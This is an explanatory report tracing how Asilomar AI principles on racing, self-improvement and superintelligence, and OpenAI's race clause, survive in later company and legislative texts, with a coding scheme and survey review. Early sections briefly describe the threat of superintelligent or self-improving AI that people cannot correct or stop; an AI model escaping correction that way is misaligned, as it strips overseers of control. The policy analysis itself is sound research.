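# How AI Safety Commitments Change When Ordinary Companies Adopt Them

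## What did the original commitments say, and who signed them?

AI safety commitments are public promises about how to develop artificial intelligence without causing serious harm. Researchers sign some of them as individuals, and companies write or sign others. The Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements from a January 2017 conference in California, were among the earliest to become widely known. Several concern machines far more capable than any that existed at the time, and the signers included leaders of laboratories that hoped to build such machines. Many companies with no such plans have since published AI principles or signed safety commitments in similar language. How much of the original meaning these companies adopted depends on the original wording and who agreed to it.

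### Superintelligence, races, self-improvement and the frontier

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans". A program that beats every human at the board game Go does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. One worry is that people may be unable to correct or stop a system that plans better than they do. Another is that whoever controls it may gain power that nobody else can check.

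Race dynamics are competition that rewards developers for moving fast at the expense of safety. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a participant's account, describes two teams equally close to superintelligence, where the first to finish gains a very large advantage. A team that stops to test its system gives the other the lead, so both teams will probably skip the tests. This can happen even if neither team is reckless and both would prefer that both test.

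Recursive self-improvement is AI improving itself or its successors, so that each gain speeds up the next. Suppose a system can do AI research and its first improvement takes a year. If each improved system needs half as long for the next step, the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, and the endless series fits into two years. If the steps get harder faster than the system gets better, progress slows instead. The arithmetic does not show which case will hold, but the first case explains the concern that people who test AI systems at human speed would have less and less time for each new version.

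The frontier is the most capable level of AI at a given time. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Other companies train smaller or specialised models, and many more train none and build products on models from other developers. A company's distance from the frontier matters because a firm that trains no large models has little direct influence over a race to superintelligence, though it may reward the companies in that race by buying from them. Principles 23, 5 and 22 of the Asilomar list cover superintelligence, race dynamics and recursive self-improvement, respectively, and this report calls them "the three clauses".

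### How the participants drafted the principles

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from powerful technologies, organised the conference at the Asilomar grounds from 5 to 8 January 2017. More than 100 people attended, from industry and from fields including economics, law and philosophy. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting of the principles. The organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology, and drafted principles from the overlaps. Before the meeting they surveyed the attendees and heavily revised the list based on the answers. At Asilomar, small groups improved some principles, added others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees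 on every version. Each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

That is a high level of agreement, although it is unclear whether the organisers set the 90% bar in advance or how many people answered the last survey. Those who agreed were also invited guests, and scholars have since criticised the process. The blogger behind Slate Star Codex thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and heard that reactions at the lunch tables ranged from eye-rolling to almost coming to blows. The blogger also credited the conference with making everyone believe that everyone valued alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

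Some signatories had reservations. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with principle 19, which says we should not assume limits to what AI can do. But he disliked its seeming implication that superhuman general AI was an imminent danger, and was "much more worried about job loss". A 90% approval threshold probably favours wording that people like Weld can accept without sharing other signatories' fears, which would help to explain why the principles contain so little detail.

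### What principles 5 and 18 to 23 require

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) divides its principles into three groups: research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. Race avoidance is in the first group. The principle on an arms race is the last in the second group, and principles 19 to 23 make up the third.

| Principle | Hazard | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
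| 5. Race Avoidance | Developers cut corners on safety | Cooperate actively to prevent this | Teams developing AI systems |
| 18. AI Arms Race | An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Avoid it | Unstated |
| 19. Capability Caution | Wrong assumptions about how far AI can go | Make no strong assumptions about upper limits | "We" |
| 20. Importance | A profound change in the history of life, badly managed | Plan and manage with care and resources to match | Unstated |
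| 21. Risks | Risks from AI, above all catastrophic or existential ones | Plan and mitigate in proportion to expected impact | Unstated |
| 22. Recursive Self-Improvement | AI that improves or copies itself, with rapid growth in quality or quantity | Apply strict safety and control measures | Unstated |
| 23. Common Good | Superintelligence that serves one state or organisation | Develop it only for widely shared ideals and everyone's benefit | Unstated; by implication, whoever develops it |

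The last column contains the least information, since only principle 5 has a duty-holder who could be identified and held to account. Most of the 23 principles use "should", but 21 and 22 use "must", so the firmest language in the longer-term group does not specify whom it applies to.

Principle 5 reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The word "race" appears only in the title. A team can honour the principle while moving as fast as it likes, provided it works with others on safety standards and does not skimp on them. The principle applies to every team that develops AI, however far from the frontier, so it is probably the easiest of the three clauses for an ordinary company to accept.

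The institute then published a series of articles on individual principles, which even sympathetic experts interpreted differently. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) wrote that the first team to a breakthrough takes the money, prestige and market power, and that a company that declines to compete may not survive. Susan Craw, an AI professor, doubted that there was any way to police the principle other than people accepting it. The philosopher Susan Schneider expected trouble from countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. The psychologist Joshua Greene considered corner-cutting selfish, because a developer raises its own chance of gain by raising everyone's chance of harm.

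John Havens of the engineering association IEEE interpreted the principle differently. He wanted to "re-invent" the idea of safety standards to include people's values and personal data, and argued that companies that took the time to do this would earn trust and make better products. This is sensible advice for a firm selling software, but it addresses a very different problem from two laboratories skipping tests on the way to superintelligence. The institute published his interpretation on its own website within seven months of the conference.

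Principles 5 and 18 both have "race" in their titles, but principle 18 is about lethal autonomous weapons. A company that renounces such weapons has done its part under principle 18 but has made no promise about commercial competition in AI.

Principles 19 and 20 are about attitude and effort, and it is hard to see how anyone could breach them. Principle 21 has more content because it calls for effort "commensurate" with "expected impact", which usually means the probability of an event multiplied by the size of the harm. Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, asked six researchers and philosophers about the principle, and one of them, Patrick Lin, objected to the word "commensurate". Lin imagined a catastrophe with a probability of 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. Suppose it would kill eight billion people. The risk would deserve almost no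 attention based on its probability alone, but nearly all of it based on the damage. The expected loss is 80 lives, which would justify a modest effort. Counting the future generations who would never live can make that figure enormous, and Lin worried that such large numbers would mislead people.

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI alignment, also found principle 21 too vague. Soares thought the attention a risk gets should depend on how much good that attention can do, so a smaller but more tractable risk may deserve more than a larger one. Soares proposed a rewrite that would have combined the principle on risk with the one on racing. In it, Soares specified the hazard as machines that can learn and plan at or above human level across many domains, and called for enough trust between research groups that nobody feels pressure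 to rush.

Weld endorsed principle 21 but emphasized present risks. The trading system of the firm Knight Capital was far less intelligent than AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, yet it lost $440 million in 45 minutes, while AlphaGo could not hurt anyone. Weld saw the immediate danger in how much power people give a system and how weakly they constrain it. That reading suits a company far from the frontier of AI development, and it is consistent with the text, because principle 21 covers all risks posed by AI systems and gives catastrophic ones priority only through the word "especially".

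Principle 22 is narrower because it applies only to systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could bring rapid growth. Because of the word "designed", a general-purpose model that happens to speed up its maker's research may fall outside it. The principle requires "strict" measures, but the drafters did not specify what they are, who checks them, or whether a developer should stop if they fail.

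Principle 23 sets a condition on whom superintelligence should serve if someone builds it, though it is easily misremembered as a warning. The hazard it addresses is a single state or organisation keeping the benefits for itself. Loss of control, the danger most people now associate with superintelligence, falls under the general language of principle 21, or under principle 22 if the system improves itself. A developer could mean well, share the benefits widely and meet principle 23, yet still build something that nobody can control.

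There is less commentary on Principles 22 and 23 than on the others. The Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists the follow-up articles, and their titles match the principles on racing, arms races, capability, importance and risk, but not 22 or 23. So for two of the three clauses, there is little beyond the sentence itself to show what the signatories took it to mean.

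### Who signed the Asilomar Principles

The list has 5,720 signatures. The California Legislature's *CA ACR96*, a resolution from the 2023–2024 session, divides them into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers (31%) and 3,923 others, whom its sponsors described as leaders in government, industry and academia. That description is too generous, because the Future of Life Institute's own page lists these people only as "others", and any visitor to the page can add a name.

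An older tally still on the principles' page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. Of the 2,178 people who signed later, 1,581 were from outside AI and robotics, so researchers in those fields made up a smaller share of the list as it grew.

It matters more whether any company signed. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), which announces that state's support, credits the endorsement to "AI research leaders at" Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI, and then lists only individuals, such as Demis Hassabis and Jeff Dean. Some scholars write that organisations adopted the principles, and the institute has encouraged that impression by calling them "the most widely adopted effort of their kind" in the same announcement.

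Six weeks earlier, the same institute had announced a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, for which it counted organisations and individuals separately. It reported signatures from over 160 AI-related companies and organisations in 36 countries and from 2,400 individuals (Future of Life Institute, 2018). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation and Hassabis as an individual. The institute evidently knew how to collect company signatures and was glad to publicise them, but it reported none for the Asilomar Principles. Its process for verifying signatures to an open letter also assumes a human signatory, since its notes describe looking for direct contact with "this person" or a public declaration by them.

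The Asilomar Principles therefore very likely have no corporate signatories. Only a check of all 5,720 entries could rule out an organisation among the 3,923 others, but one or two organisations would not make the list a corporate commitment.

A personal signature binds at most the person who signs, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the principles set up no enforceable policies. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and now runs Anthropic, signed the principles. Any obligation this created was Amodei's and never applied to OpenAI. The same is true of signatories at companies further from the frontier of AI development. Two IBM researchers, Guruduth Banavar and Francesca Rossi, signed the principles and commented in the institute's article on the drafting. Banavar discussed personal privacy. Rossi discussed value alignment, the principle that an AI system's goals should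 match human values, and wanted to extend it to systems that work closely with a human who makes the final decision. Two comments are limited evidence, but neither addresses the three clauses or commits IBM to anything.

A company can adopt the Asilomar Principles only by putting their content into its own document or by signing a later text that contains it.

### The race clause in the OpenAI Charter

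OpenAI wrote its own Charter in 2018. It doesn't mention Asilomar, but it contains the best-known promise about racing that any AI company has made. The promise concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since a system could meet it without greatly outperforming anyone.

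The clause concerns the risk that late-stage AGI development becomes a race with no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, and a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

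This promise is much firmer than principle 5. It names who must act, sets a trigger with a rough number, and requires an action that would be a major sacrifice for the company. Its conditions are weak, because OpenAI decides whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it is, and a company in a race has every reason to decide that the rival is neither aligned nor close. The clause does not require OpenAI to slow down while it is ahead. In the next part of the Charter, OpenAI commits to being "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The Charter has no clause on recursive self-improvement.

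OpenAI later cited the promise as evidence of good incentives. *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions it next to the cap on investors' returns, in slightly softer words, as a clause about assisting other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing with them. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, sets out five new principles for the company and omits the promise. It says instead that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This wording has no trigger and does not oblige OpenAI to stop competing with anyone. Euronews (2026) described the change as OpenAI no longer stepping aside for a safer competitor. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so it is uncertain whether the company has withdrawn the promise or only stopped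 repeating it.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that quoted principle 20 and complained that nobody was doing the planning it required. The letter asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not.

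On 22 October 2025 the institute released a one-sentence statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public is strongly in favour. Principle 23 allowed development for the right purpose, whereas the 2025 statement would prohibit it for any purpose until both conditions are met. The statement also shifts the duty from developers to governments, which would have to impose the prohibition.

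The signatories are again individuals, but a much broader group. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 at the launch, and by June 2026 the Future of Life Institute's count was 134,015, over twenty times the Asilomar total. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) named the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the political strategist Steve Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson. People from the AI industry also signed, but they were less senior than in 2017. A Future of Life Institute newsletter mentions the AI company executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Hassabis had signed the Asilomar Principles while running DeepMind, but none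 of the signatories the institute highlighted in 2025 was running a frontier developer. A likely reason is that signing principle 23 did not require the head of such a company to stop developing AI, whereas the 2025 statement would halt that work if governments acted on it.

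## How can one tell whether a clause has survived?

Principle 23 and the 2025 statement are both about superintelligence, but the principle permits work that the statement would halt. Someone who only searched for the word "superintelligence" would find it in both texts and might conclude that the commitment had not changed. Content analysis is more reliable. Researchers write rules for sorting passages into categories, apply them to every text, and check whether a second person using the same rules gets the same results.

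### A coding scheme

Surveys of AI principles mostly sort documents by theme, which is too coarse for following a single promise. A finer method compares later documents with an earlier one, called the source text. The coder splits a clause in the source text into four parts: the hazard, the trigger (the condition under which the clause applies), the duty, and the duty-holder who has to act. OpenAI's 2018 promise about racing has all four. Its trigger is a safety-conscious rival getting close to AGI first, and its named duty-holder is OpenAI. Principle 5 has no trigger, because it applies to teams developing AI at all times.

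The coder then looks for the matching passage in the later text and assigns one of four codes:

- Verbatim: the words are the same, apart from punctuation and layout.
- Paraphrased: the clause has new wording but keeps its hazard, its duty and the party that owes the duty.
- Reframed: the wording or the heading remains, but it now refers to a different hazard or duty.
- Dropped: nothing in the later text corresponds to the clause.

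If a duty moves from one party to another, the coder marks the clause "reframed", because the promise now binds someone else. If the source names no duty-holder and the later text does, the coder can still mark the clause "paraphrased". A softer verb, such as "should" in place of "must", does not change the code, but the coder notes it. The coder also notes changes to the trigger, because a clause can keep its hazard and duty yet apply to no system the company will ever build.

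Reframing is probably the easiest change to miss. Suppose a retailer writes, under the heading "Self-improving AI", that any recommendation system retrained on customers' purchases by its own process must pass strict privacy checks. The heading and the word "strict" recall principle 22, but the hazard is now misuse of personal data. John Havens stretched "safety standards" in principle 5 to cover people's values and data, and a company that adopted his reading would also be reframing the principle.

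### Principle 22 in later texts

In the Future of Life Institute's wording, principle 22 has three of the four parts but lacks a duty-holder. The hazard is a rapid increase in the quality or number of AI systems. The trigger is that someone designed a system to improve or copy itself in a way that could cause such an increase. The duty is to subject such systems to "strict safety and control measures".

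The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), a resolution also known as ACR 215, reproduces the whole list. The drafters added a comma to principle 12 but changed nothing in principle 22, so principle 22 is coded "verbatim". LegiScan's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) lists 73 sponsors from both main parties and a Senate vote of 39 to 0. But the resolution only expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" and has the Assembly's chief clerk send out copies, so it does not require anyone to apply strict measures.

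In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, Kevin Kiley, the Assembly member who led the effort, said the endorsement would help to "reinforce California's competitive edge in the field of artificial intelligence" while spreading the benefits. Jessica Cussins, who led the institute's AI policy work, called in the same announcement for norms that "counteract dangerous race dynamics". Both could be right, since a state might gain an edge by becoming known for safe AI. Still, Kiley was promoting the principles as an aid to competition, even though one of them is meant to limit the harm competition does to safety. A coder should treat his statement as a separate text, because it leaves out Principle 22, on self-improving machines, which the resolution includes verbatim.

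In 2023 another Assembly member, Hoover, introduced a second resolution, ACR 96, with the same 23 principles, again including principle 22 verbatim. *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing that July, describes the measure as "virtually identical" to the first. Julie Salley, who prepared the analysis, contrasted the resolution with a one-sentence statement from that May, in which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined others in saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Salley wrote that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement. This may be accurate in the narrow sense that none of the principles mentions extinction, but principle 21, which Salley reprinted in full, refers to "catastrophic or existential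 risks". Salley suggested using the principles to guide policies on facial recognition, licence plate readers, social media feeds and automated decision tools. The committee's staff seem to have read the document as mainly about issues like these, even though it included the longer-term principles.

The second resolution, ACR 96, passed the Assembly but not the Senate. CalMatters' *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), from that news organisation's tracker of state legislation, shows that the Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August 2023 and that the Senate referred it to its Judiciary Committee nine days later. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) for 30 November 2024 records that the Senate returned it "without further action" at the end of the session, along with hundreds of other measures. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry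 in an online collection of AI governance documents, wrongly lists the resolution as enacted on that date, perhaps because a person or program mistook the last entry in the record for enactment. A count of endorsements based on that database would therefore be one too high.

The AI Ethics Lab at Rutgers University has a glossary entry on the Asilomar Principles, which its editors mark as unfinished. In its version of principle 22, designers should give systems "capable of" self-improvement or self-replication "safeguards to ensure their actions remain beneficial and under meaningful human control". Changing "designed to" to "capable of" broadens the clause to cover a general-purpose model that can improve itself although nobody built it for that. The entry also weakens the clause by dropping "must", "strict" and the rapid increase that made self-improvement a special worry. The best code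 is "paraphrased", since the passage still asks for safety and control measures on AI that improves or copies itself, but it is a close call.

AGORA's entry on ACR 96 opens with a 37-word machine-written summary, which carries a warning that no editor has reviewed it. The summary lists safety, transparency, value alignment, shared benefit and privacy, then cooperation between researchers and policymakers and the avoidance of "an AI arms race". It omits self-improvement and superintelligence. It also leaves out the lethal autonomous weapons that principle 18 is about, so a reader could easily take "arms race" to mean a race between AI companies.

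| Text | Hazard | Trigger | Duty | Duty-holder | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 22 | Rapid increase in quality or quantity | Design for self-improvement or self-replication that could cause it | Strict safety and control measures | Unstated | Source text |
| California resolutions, 2018 and 2023 | Same | Same | Same | Unstated | Verbatim |
| Rutgers glossary entry | Harmful actions, or loss of human control | Capability for self-improvement or self-replication | Safeguards | By implication, designers | Paraphrased |
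| AGORA summary | None | None | None | None | Dropped |

The Rutgers and AGORA pages both reprint principle 22 in full below their summaries. A coder who treated each page as a single text would mark both as verbatim and miss any changes in the summaries, so reprints and summaries need separate codes. Passages in a company's own words are usually better evidence of what it thinks it has agreed to.

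However, omission from a summary is weak evidence about anyone's opinion, because nobody can fit 23 principles into 37 words. Summaries can also add material. The Rutgers entry includes "avoiding unfair bias", although the word "bias" appears nowhere in the 23 principles. None of the four codes covers additions, so the coder has to list them separately.

### Agreement between coders

Two careful people could easily code the Rutgers sentence differently. One might code it as paraphrased because it still requires safety and control, and the other as reframed because it no longer mentions the rapid increase. If such disagreements are common, the results depend on who did the coding.

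To measure the problem, two people code the same texts without consulting each other. Suppose they read 50 company documents and decide whether principle 22 is "kept" (verbatim or paraphrased) or "lost" (reframed or dropped) in each. These numbers are invented:

| | Coder B: kept | Coder B: lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: kept | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Coder A: lost | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

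The coders agree on 6 + 36 = 42 documents, so their percentage agreement is 84%. But they would often agree even by guessing, because each coder chooses "lost" 80% of the time and "kept" 20% of the time. Two people guessing at these rates would both choose "kept" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and both choose "lost" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a chance agreement of 68%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement the coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

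κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A coder who marked every document "lost" without opening it would agree with Coder A 80% of the time and get a kappa of 0. There is no natural cut-off, but many researchers would consider 0.5 too low, tighten the rules and start again. In the table, at least one coder found the clause in 14 documents, but both found it in only 6 of those.

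Percent agreement, such as the 75.6% between scorers who rated companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each score was. Kappa also has limits. Its basic form treats a disagreement between "verbatim" and "paraphrased" as seriously as one between "verbatim" and "dropped", although a weighted version can correct this. Two coders can also agree perfectly because they misread the text in the same way.

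### Signatures and distance from the frontier

The same clause means different things depending on who adopts it, so the comparison involves the adopters as well as the wording. A list of signatories can show who signed a text, whether they signed as a person or an organisation, and sometimes when they signed and who employed them. Dan Weld objected to a principle he had signed, but the list would not show that, because it does not record which clauses a signatory cared about.

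The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) explains that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member. These checks help establish that a signatory exists, but not that the signatory's employer agreed to the letter or even knew about it.

Descriptions of signatories can also become more impressive as they are repeated. The sponsors of the California resolutions changed the institute's "others" to leaders in government, industry and academia, and the committee's staff then wrote of "world leaders" in those fields. It is safer to check the list of signatories itself.

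For companies, the most useful fact to add is how far each one is from the frontier. The three tiers are frontier developers, developers of smaller or specialised models, and users of other companies' models. A company that trains its own system for a narrow purpose, such as reading medical scans, belongs in the second tier.

A company's tier should be the one it occupied when it signed or published the text, because both the frontier and the company can move afterward. Many firms train another developer's model a little further on their own data. They fit best among the users, unless they release the result as a model for others to build on. The tiers measure what a company trains, not how much influence it has. A chip maker or cloud provider may train nothing and still supply the computing resources that frontier developers need to race each other.

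With both codes and tiers, a researcher can test whether distance explains the changes. If it does, companies that use other companies' models should drop principle 22 more often than frontier developers do. If companies in every tier drop it at similar rates, something else must explain the changes, perhaps the clause's vague wording or lawyers' advice. The texts compared must also date from about the same period, or a change in fashion could look like an effect of distance.

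### Errors of inference

"Dropped" describes a text, not its drafters' views, as another California resolution from 2023, which died in committee, shows. Its sponsors wanted the US government to impose a moratorium of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, according to CalMatters (2023). In the passage that cites the Asilomar Principles, the drafters used principle 20, on planning and managing advanced AI with care, but left out principle 22, on self-improving AI. They can hardly have thought self-improving AI needed less control than principle 22 demands, since they wanted to stop the training of far more ordinary systems.

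Legislatures can also be silent for procedural reasons. On 23 August 2023, the day the Senate sent ACR 96 to the Judiciary Committee, the state filed a different AI resolution that both chambers had adopted. That resolution, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), affirmed the principles of President Biden's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", none of which is about AI that improves itself. The Assembly had just voted 74 to 0 for the Asilomar list, and the Legislature had already endorsed it in 2018, so a second endorsement would have added little. The adopted resolution therefore doesn't show that California considered the long-term principles and chose the near-term ones. Showing that a clause was rejected requires positive evidence, such as a vote against it, a draft with it struck out, or a statement explaining why it was removed.

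Similar wording does not prove descent either. The moratorium resolution cites the Asilomar Principles, but its drafters most likely took the passage from the open letter of March 2023 rather than directly from the Principles. The letter quotes the same principle, makes the same complaint that nobody is doing the planning, and asks for the same six-month moratorium with the same GPT-4 threshold.

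Small oddities can help show where a text was copied from. Principle 12 has an extra comma in both the 2018 and 2023 resolutions, but not in the institute's version. This suggests the 2023 drafters copied the 2018 resolution, although drafters who follow the same house style might add the comma independently. The opening paragraphs are stronger evidence, because they match almost word for word and have no counterpart in the principles. Common phrases such as "benefit of humanity" prove very little, since two companies could arrive at them separately.

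Even a clause copied verbatim from a known source is evidence of what a company's document says, not of what the company does. A company might publish principle 22 in full but have no system it could apply to, while another might tightly control the AI agents that do its research without publishing anything about those controls. To find out what companies do, researchers need other evidence, such as test results, incident reports, safety spending and accounts from staff.

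Finally, web pages change, and the dates on them are unreliable. The Future of Life Institute's account of the Asilomar drafting is dated 18 January 2017, ten days after the conference ended, yet it describes the principles as having "since become" one of the most influential sets of their kind, so somebody presumably edited it later. The institute's page for the principles gives a publication date of 11 August 2017, seven months after the meeting. The institute also dates its superintelligence statement 22 September 2025, a month before the launch.

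Coders should save a copy of each page, record the date, and code the copy. When a clause is missing from a company's current page, they should check older versions in a web archive before marking it as dropped, because the page looks the same whether the company deleted the promise or never made it. It also helps to search the rest of the company's website. OpenAI left its promise to assist a safer rival out of its 2026 principles, but the Charter that contains the promise was still online months later.

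## What did companies keep when they wrote their own AI principles?

Most of the early company principles appeared soon after the Asilomar conference. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) covers 200 sets of AI guidelines, of which 129 date from 2017 to 2019, including 61 from 2018. Companies wrote about 48 of the 200. These companies kept many of the principles the Asilomar list shares with other documents, such as fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Researchers have found very little about superintelligence in company principles, and hardly anyone has checked them for mentions of racing or self-improvement.

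### How researchers surveyed the principles

The surveys differ in what they could detect. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) searched 27 documents for words on ten topics chosen in advance. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) drew its categories from the 84 documents it reviewed and identified 11 principles. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) checked 22 prominent guidelines for 22 issues. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) sorted 36 documents into eight themes.

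Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) used a finer scale in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*. Two people read each of 112 documents and scored 25 topics as absent (0), minor (1) or substantive (2). They then spent more than 40 hours settling their disagreements. Corrêa and colleagues identified 17 principles in their 200 documents and recorded whether each document addressed present problems, future ones or both. One person made the judgment about present and future problems for the whole sample, which keeps it consistent but means that agreement between coders can't be measured.

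| Survey | Documents | From companies | Code closest to the three clauses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 27 | 10 | AGI and superintelligence | Most documents do not cover it |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 19 | Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 documents, mostly about other harms |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 4 | Dual use, military and AI arms race | 8 documents |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 8 | Safety and security | 81% of documents |
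| Schiff and colleagues | 112 | 26 | AGI and existential threats | Among the six least covered of 25 topics |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | About 48 | Focus on long-term problems | 2% long-term only, 52% both long- and short-term |

None of these researchers report a figure for AI that improves itself. In the scheme that Jobin and colleagues used, principle 22 would probably count as non-maleficence, which covers safety, security, harm and precaution. So would a bank's promise that its chatbot will not leak personal data. The harms these documents mention are mainly discrimination, loss of privacy and bodily injury. Superintelligence has no separate category, and rarity alone doesn't explain this, since solidarity got one with only six documents.

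The samples are also old. Jobin and colleagues stopped collecting documents in April 2019 and Schiff and colleagues in July 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. So the surveys are good evidence about the first wave of company principles but weak evidence about later revisions.

### The principles that companies kept

Companies favour reliability most, a category that includes safety and security. Corrêa and colleagues found it in 87.5% of company documents. Governments most often asked for transparency (89.5%) and civil society groups for fairness (88.2%). Corrêa and colleagues also report that, in a survey by Fjeld and colleagues, 88% of company documents (seven of eight) referred to human rights, compared with 46% of government documents. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies don't write only about narrow technical matters.

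The most common principles tend to be ones that engineers can act on. Hagendorff noted that privacy, fairness and accountability each appear in about 80% of the guidelines, and that technical ways to address them exist or are in development. Google, Microsoft and Facebook, for instance, had already released software for detecting bias. Schiff and colleagues likewise found that companies stress bias and transparency. Jobin and colleagues reported that technical solutions for transparency come mostly from the private sector. They also reported that companies tend to describe the benefits of AI as benefits to customers.

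Companies seem to omit whole topics more than they water down the ones they include. Schiff and colleagues found that the average company document covers 12 of the 25 topics, compared with 16.6 for governments and 15.5 for non-governmental organisations. Companies discuss the topics they choose about as fully as governments do. Their average score across all 25 topics is lower (0.76, compared with 1.02 for governments) because each missing topic counts as zero. Dividing total points by topics covered gives about 1.6 points per topic for companies (19 / 12) and 1.5 for governments (25.5 / 16.6). However, the coders judged depth relative to a document's length, so a single clear sentence in a short list could earn the full two points.

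Hagendorff's averages understate the gap between company documents and those from science. His industry documents cover 9.1 issues on average, compared with 10.8 for those from science. But only four of his eight industry documents come from single companies (Microsoft, Google, DeepMind and IBM), and those cover six issues each. The other four are two editions of a very long text from the engineering association IEEE, which cover 14 and 18 issues, and two lists from groups of companies, which cover 9 and 8.

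Lack of space doesn't explain the missing clauses well. The Asilomar Principles cover 12 of Hagendorff's issues, as well as superintelligence and self-improvement, in only 646 words by his count. Google's 2018 principles were longer, at 882 words, and IBM's guide for designers ran to 4,488. Of the four documents, only Microsoft's list, at 75 words, might have left clauses out because it was so short.

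*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reports an even narrower range, with industry principles stressing the benefits of AI and entirely omitting its effect on jobs, the regulation of AI systems and environmental sustainability. That probably isn't true of all companies, because Schiff and colleagues found some that expressed concern about unemployment, though these companies may see it as a problem for governments to solve. The 2024 review also found that few documents of any kind pay attention to future AI systems or express caution about dangerous capabilities. If so, companies were like most other organisations in leaving out long-term risks.

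### Superintelligence and long-term risk

Zeng and colleagues made the most direct search for superintelligence. They chose keywords by hand, including "AGI" and "superintelligence", and then added words with similar meanings. To find these they used word2vec, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. If we treat two such lists as arrows a and b, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

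similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers ranked the candidate words by similarity and cut each list at the first word with an obviously different meaning. A document counted as covering a topic if any word on the final list appeared in it even once.

This test is lenient, since a company could pass it by mentioning superintelligence only to dismiss it. Most of the 27 documents still failed. The ten industry documents include OpenAI's Charter, which is about AGI throughout, so ordinary companies probably did worse than industry as a whole. Zeng and colleagues caution that a missing topic may reflect a different emphasis rather than a lack of thought.

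According to Schiff and colleagues, even the documents that discuss AGI and existential threats mostly describe them as uncertain or unrealistic, and therefore not a current priority. They cite government reports from the United States and Austria as examples. Under their scoring scheme, a document that dismisses the danger still scores at least 1 for the topic, so fewer documents must contain anything like principle 21 or 23 than mention the subject.

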